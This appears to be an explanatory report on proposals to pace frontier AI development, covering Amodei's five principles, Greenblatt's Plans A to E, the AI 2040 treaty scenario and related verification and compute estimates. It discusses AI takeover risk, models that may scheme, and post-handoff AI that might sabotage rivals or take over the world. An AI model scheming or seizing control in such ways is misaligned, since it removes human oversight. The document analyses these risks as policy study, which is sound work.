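On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. The table combines his outline with details from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and other reports.

| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks when they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
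| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block unsafe ones | Outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get access similar to an employee's | Six METR researchers since mid-October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A new model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next | 14 days |
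| Pacing the frontier | Authorities can block training or use if capabilities pass set limits and safety has not kept up | Training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks |

Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Under the 14-day rule, a new model can still do safety research straight away.

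Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible choice is to stop. He now thinks he should have described the car as slowing only to 85 km/h.

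Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because the previous model can keep working during each wait. Suppose each new model would make research 50% faster. During a 60-day wait, the old model would do the work the new one could have done in 40 days, so the wait would delay research by only 20 days.

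| Wait after each model | Total delay over six generations if research stops | Total delay if the previous model keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 4 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 6 months |

The wait would matter more in a very fast intelligence explosion. If AI could build its own successor in a week, a 14-day wait would still allow about 17 generations a year, but a 60-day wait would allow only five or six. A longer wait also gives people a better chance to correct their first impressions. Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its first account of the Mythos 5 break-ins, long after a 14-day wait would have ended.

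### Do the delays fit inside the leads?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are only a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, the delay uses up almost half of its lead. It uses up only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months.

The legal waiting period would reduce the United States' lead over China much more. On the assumptions in the table, if Chinese companies did not wait too, a 90-day wait would use up all of a six-month lead or half of a twelve-month one. A 60-day wait would leave a little of the six-month lead. But because the law would apply to every American frontier company, it would change their ranking much less, which is the main reason a company willing to slow down would want a law.

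Anthropic's rivals had not clearly followed its example by the end of November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and quotes a Google manager who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

There is some evidence that a company can survive a longer delay. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic still went public in November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay was announced, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought. They might react differently to a delay that let a competitor take Anthropic's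 customers.

### Who should set the pace?

The blogger behind Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot see the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. He does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. But the filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as an example to the industry.

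Some politicians want to take the decision away from the companies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei agrees that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, but he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants its medical and economic benefits, fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and believes it can be built safely. The choice between pacing and a ban depends mainly on this last belief. Pacing could be enough if a year or two of extra work would make superintelligence reasonably safe, but it mostly postpones the disaster if MIRI is right that present methods will almost certainly fail.

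Signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February policy change. Amodei answers that he wants to show that careful development is possible and put pressure on rivals to copy it, rather than win a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

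A developer can consistently take part in a race and ask for rules to limit it. A fishing crew can likewise support a quota and keep fishing until there is one, since stopping alone would not save the fish. Anthropic's need to stay in business and study strong models may justify building them. It is a weaker justification for being the company that advances the frontier, and the signatories' complaint is strongest on that point.

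From the other side, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off.

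Such rules can entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain, but some details of Amodei's proposal suggest otherwise. InfoCom reports that he would let individual states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. A business that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for one lenient national law and immunity for companies that complied. The waiting period would also apply to companies at the frontier, so a newcomer with a weaker model would not have to wait.

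TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes an earlier draft, a confidential proposal from October that would also have allowed blocking a model for a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This draft is harder to interpret because a high threshold limits what Le Pogam's overzealous official could do, but also makes it less likely that an official would ever stop one of Anthropic's own models.

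### China

President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. The table of waiting periods supports his concern, since a rule that delayed the United States by six months could eliminate its lead.

Amodei's answer is to widen the American lead over China. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres abroad, and do more to stop the theft of model weights and secret algorithms. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could no longer learn from American ones, which suggests that this approach could gain a useful amount of time. If American developers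 slowed down, followers would also have less to copy.

These measures might not work well enough, however, and they could make cooperation harder. A government trying to cut China off from chips also has to persuade China that a joint slowdown is not another way of keeping it behind. Amodei wants both the chip restrictions and a joint slowdown, and it is unclear how compatible they are. A lead allows a limited delay, but a rival that keeps moving will eventually catch up. A slowdown of several years would need China to take part.

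### What verification would need

Verification might not have to be perfect. Suppose the two fully hostile teams from earlier, who don't know their own abilities, agree to be completely safe. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one secretly cuts its safety to about 82%, its chance of winning rises to two thirds, but its expected payoff rises only to about 0.54 because it now also risks disaster. A penalty worth a tenth of the prize would deter it if inspectors caught cheats about 45% of the time.

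This works only for teams that believe in the danger. A team that thinks precautions are pointless would expect to double its payoff by dropping them all, and the same penalty would not deter it even if it were sure to get caught. Weak enforcement therefore fails to deter the teams that most need to be restrained.

Embedded evaluators are the most developed part of any system so far. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, though bank supervisors have legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

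With full access to the company's records, evaluators could easily check when a large training run began. The 14-day rule would be harder to check, because they would have to know which model worked on each research project and whether the project was about safety or capability. Much research is about both, and Anthropic currently decides how to classify it.

Monitoring compute would help with developers that do not let evaluators in, because a large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is difficult to hide completely. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 10^26 operations today could take about a ninth of that in two years. Inspectors who looked only for runs above a fixed size would miss more and more of the dangerous ones. They would also have trouble spotting automated research, because thousands of AI agents working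 on the next model may look much like thousands working for customers. The July letter's signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace the whole frontier, and the accord has not supplied them.

Penalties would require a law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and their leaders want to act on AI. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive, and Trump can veto a bill. Until a law passes, a company that abandons its waiting period will mostly risk embarrassment.

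The United States and China have much less in place. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it wouldn't show either side whether the other had stopped training. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a slowdown, and said that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to prove they had slowed. Missile inspectors had an easier job because they were counting large objects that had only one use. For AI, each country would probably have to let the other's inspectors see how its most valuable chips were being used, and trust the inspectors not to steal what was running on those chips.

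## How much do different plans change the odds?

Time, researchers and compute usually come together. A government worried enough to give researchers three extra years would probably pay for more researchers too, while a company that refuses to slow down is unlikely to give its safety team much compute. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) therefore compares five combinations of the three, ordered by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover.

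| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time for safety | Staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Very large investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | The company works on misalignment, then makes a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
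| D | A few people inside a company | Little or none | A small team with limited compute |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can test them. But they are so far apart that doubling the first and halving the second would still leave a gap, with 14% under Plan A and about 38% under Plan E.

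Even so, Greenblatt advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, and thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The table below gives an example of why someone might neglect the safest plan. The overall risk is the sum, across all five plans, of each plan's chance multiplied by the risk under it. Only the 7% and the 75% are Greenblatt's numbers, and the others are illustrative.

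| Plan | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.4 points |
| B | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| C | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| D | 40% | 55% | 22 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15 points |
| All | 100% | | 49% |

Three quarters of the risk comes from Plans D and E. Making Plan D a tenth safer would cut the overall risk by 2.2 percentage points, whereas making Plan A a tenth safer would hardly change it. Achieving the same cut through politics would require raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to almost 10% and lowering the chance of Plan D by the same amount. Which of the two is harder depends on the person, and may be different for a senator than for a machine-learning engineer.

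### A company with a few months to spare

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, have written a roadmap for Plan C. As *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains, they assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and will spend most of that lead on safety.

The company begins with a preparation phase, while AI is still too weak to threaten the world or transform safety research. This phase ends when AI makes research labour about three times as productive. It may already be over at Anthropic, since METR found a doubling in overall progress there, which probably required a larger speed-up in research labour.

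In the second phase, AI is capable enough to help a great deal with safety research, but also to scheme. The company keeps improving its models while using them for safety work. It also has them work on ways to gain time, such as devices that would let countries check each other's compliance with a treaty, or demonstrations that might persuade governments to act.

The pause described earlier comes next, when the AI has the minimum general ability needed for a handoff. The company hands over to its AI once the AI seems aligned enough and good enough at safety research.

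Greenblatt and Larsen place the pause there because a month of pausing produces more safety research when AI can do more of the work. Suppose the company can pause for five months. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, those months yield 15 months of work, and at ten times as fast they yield 50. Researchers can also study a system closer to the one they will have to trust. Pausing later, with a smarter AI, would add danger but not much speed, because people would have to hold the AI back until they understood what it had done. The argument also assumes that the danger before this point is fairly low, though according to the summary this assumption is not stated explicitly.

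One exception is a company with an unusually large lead, which could pause earlier and still have time left at the handoff level. Bad security can be another reason to slow down early. If a Chinese rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, slowing the leader also slows the rival, so the leader loses little of its lead. In a Plan D company, by contrast, the safety team may be unable to stop anyone from training stronger models, and may need a stronger model before it can finish even basic preparations.

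Greenblatt and Larsen still think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result. A few months may not be enough to learn how dangerous the system is, and the company would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because it feared a less careful rival more. After the handoff, the AI systems would still have to deal with that rival. They might outpace it, persuade it to adopt an alignment method that takes little effort, get a government to restrain it, or sabotage it, which at the extreme could mean the leading company taking over the world.

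The other options also have problems. The roadmap suggests, with very low confidence, that powerful AI and a huge effort might make it possible to run human minds as software within 3 to 5 years, which is far longer than the company's lead. The company could also stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it and give them its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen find it quite plausible that this will seem obviously right in hindsight, but they expect chief executives to resist it strongly.

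### A decade instead of a year

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, including Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo, present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want the change to happen over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

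In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner offers China a deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan but speaks only for himself, describes the deal's main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They then use sales records and the sheer size of data centres to find the existing chips, and expect to locate 98.5% of them. Finally, they move almost all chips into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

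Kokotajlo told Lawfare that there would be two kinds of data centre. One kind would serve customers and keep their conversations as private as they are now, and slow connections between its chips would make it very inefficient for training. The other kind would be used for research and training, and companies would have to publish what they did there. Axios reports that companies could keep only the model weights secret. Outsiders could then check whether a company was following the rules, and other companies could catch up with the leaders.

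From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the middle of the decade, they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. AI at that level still transforms the economy, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs and most people live on a dividend from AI profits. By then, countries also agree to let their economies no more than double each year, partly for security. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would become nine times larger relative to China's in ten years.

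The pause is mainly meant to give people time to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that they could do this in ten years without AI help. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. One author concedes in *AI 2040 Plan A* that it may be very hard to make AI good enough at philosophy for a handoff, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. The hope is that many people would make progress on the problem during years of access to human-level AI.

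In the story, once people are confident around 2040 that the systems are aligned, they give AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. A president would still decide ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles during a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander calls this timing a narrative convenience, and would wait until 2100 if the aligned AI systems asked for that long.

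The authors oppose waiting that long before the handover because they doubt the treaty would last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A secret project might also catch up eventually, and better technology might let someone train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers.

If the deal collapsed, the world would have far more chips than when the deal began. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and that a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. A step to superintelligence that would have taken a year at the start of the deal might take four months with ten times the compute, or five weeks with a hundred times. He would therefore fit new data centres with kill switches that either country could use. A cruder version would put American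 data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them, although the owners would presumably destroy their chips first.

Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if Plan A goes ahead, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His figure may cover more than AI takeover, so it does not necessarily conflict with Greenblatt's 7%. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions, AI would more likely than not turn on people. By his estimates, shifting one percentage point of probability from the current path to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by at least a third of a point.

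The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack, and lowered his estimate of the chance of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. Since a single incident lowered his estimate for a race by a third, small differences between such estimates don't mean much.

### Would the two governments agree?

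Many of the critics cited by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think at least one government would refuse the deal. One of them, Yishan, expects China to accept equality with the United States but not a deal that keeps it in second place. Another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both critics are right, no deal would be acceptable to both countries.

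Alexander answers that China is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Kokotajlo adds that Americans also have reasons to want limits, since they could lose control of their AI or see a president use it to become a dictator. He compares the deal to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials worked together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that enemies can cooperate closely against a common danger, but both governments recognized the threat from Germany, whereas many officials doubt that AI could take over the world.

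Richard Ngo, who helped the authors improve the plan, worries that their talk of a race with China may encourage one. Kokotajlo thinks he may be right. He also now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese developers build so much on American work, regulating American companies would slow both countries even before they reached a deal.

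Timing may be a bigger problem. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the plan, says in one reply that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal started deep into an intelligence explosion. In the story, the new president acts in 2029. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his forecast the deal would quite likely come too late. The same reply recommends seeking a deal as soon as possible, including with the Trump administration.

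Greenblatt accepts that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but thinks it is worth pursuing, because inspections and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest badly. A president who obtained only the inspections would still know much more about Chinese AI than the president does now.

### Cheaper methods and hidden chips

A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post argues that limits on data centres will fail if researchers publish a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wants governments to restrict what AI researchers tell one another, as the US government once did with military radar, whereas Plan A would do nearly the opposite.

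One reply is that Plan A also includes strong measures to slow the development of better algorithms. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs that work with much less compute than the leading models use have been rare. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe. And if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. These are good reasons not to rely on secrecy, but the danger of a breakthrough remains. Even a 2% chance each year would add up to about 18% over a decade.

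Hidden chips are easier to estimate. The team thinks a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a project with 1% of the compute would work about a tenth as fast as one with all of it, so it would take about ten years to do what the larger project could do in one. Alexander likewise reports that a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive.

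Tom Davidson, co-author of the model of software progress described earlier, calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion if the deal fails. Some supporters of a slowdown would therefore limit chips and let algorithms improve, and one thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The opposite argument, from the follow-up discussion, is that new algorithms, unlike new chips, can leak to a secret project. More chips make an open collapse of the deal more dangerous and better algorithms make cheating more dangerous, so the choice depends on which failure seems more likely.

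### Who would hold the power?

The technologist Ramez Naam believes the authors mean well but calls their plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". He thinks its restrictions violate at least the spirit of constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He also doubts that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, so he thinks people would be giving up freedom to avoid a danger that may not exist.

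Kokotajlo replies that an unrestrained race would concentrate power much more, by giving one chief executive or president control of an army of superintelligences. Under Plan A, several countries would have leading AI companies. Anyone could also inspect the training records for signs that, for instance, a chatbot with 100 million users had a secret instruction to favour one candidate in an election.

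This answer is good for companies but weaker for governments. Two governments that jointly decided who could train AI would have great power over everyone else, and after ten years they might not want to give it up. Publishing research would expose some abuses, but it wouldn't give a small country any way to stop them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thinks an off switch that lets any of a few countries stop everyone's AI, including its own, concentrates less power than one that lets them cut off only their enemies. He would side with the critics if he were sure AI would remain an ordinary technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were sure superintelligence was coming by 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more open to a pause. thezvi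 likes the idea but doubts people would keep to it, because they have already crossed so many red lines.

### Stopping altogether

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan A would probably fail for a technical reason. He argues that people working with AI on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers and then proceed. He prefers "Plan S", a complete shutdown, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to adopt Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a similar aim. It concedes that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* reports that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher also favour building an off switch and then halting, in effect because that strategy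 depends on the fewest conditions.

*AI 2040* takes Plan S seriously but expects a permanent halt to break down. Suppose any such treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It then has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Plan A is better if ten years with human-level AI would be enough to solve alignment. If the work needs thirty years, Plan A would push ahead too soon and Plan S would probably collapse first, unless a halt gave people fewer reasons to leave the treaty.

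### One more month, researcher or chip

Between Plan E and Plan A, Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk falls by 68 percentage points, while lead time rises by about 120 months. If every month of lead time reduced the risk equally, each would remove a little under 0.6 points, and a careful company with a lead of five and a half months would still face a 72% risk. Anyone who expects that company to face a much lower risk must think the first months reduce risk more than the later ones.

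In the second table's illustrative risks, earlier months of added time reduce risk more than later ones. Moving from Plan D to the middle of Plan C's range removes about 2.7 percentage points of risk per month. From there to two years, the middle of Plan B's range, each month removes about 1.1 points, and each month beyond that removes only 0.14. The plans differ in more than time, including in staff and motives, so these figures overstate what delay alone could do.

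An extra month therefore seems most valuable in Plan C, where leaders would use it for safety and have few others. In Plan D, they would probably spend it on a stronger model. Greenblatt and Larsen's reasoning suggests saving most of the lead for the handoff level, unless rivals are advancing mainly by copying. That may be true of Chinese companies but is less likely to be true of OpenAI.

Extra researchers probably matter most in Plan D. By the square-root formula, adding an eleventh person to a team of ten raises its output by about 5%, while adding one person to a field of 600 raises its output by less than 0.1%. The larger gain depends on the small team having access to the model that matters and on somebody acting on the team's findings. Under Plan A, one more alignment researcher would add little to a billion AI researchers, but an engineer who builds reliable inspection devices now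 could make the treaty more likely. Plan E has hardly any safety work to join, and Greenblatt recommends trying to increase political will.

More safety compute would also help most in Plan D, where raising a team's share from 1% to 2% would double the experiments it could run. In Plan C, by the time of the pause, people's ability to understand the results may limit the research more than chips do.

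Governments could also limit the compute that goes to research as a whole. Kokotajlo suggests, among other smaller measures, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. For a company that now gives half its compute to research, his rule of thumb implies that a year of progress would take about 18 and a half months. The extra time, more than six months, would be comparable to the lead in Plan C and would not require a treaty with China. But if the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, 20% of it would then equal the half it uses for research today, so the limit would have to tighten every year to keep research from speeding up again.
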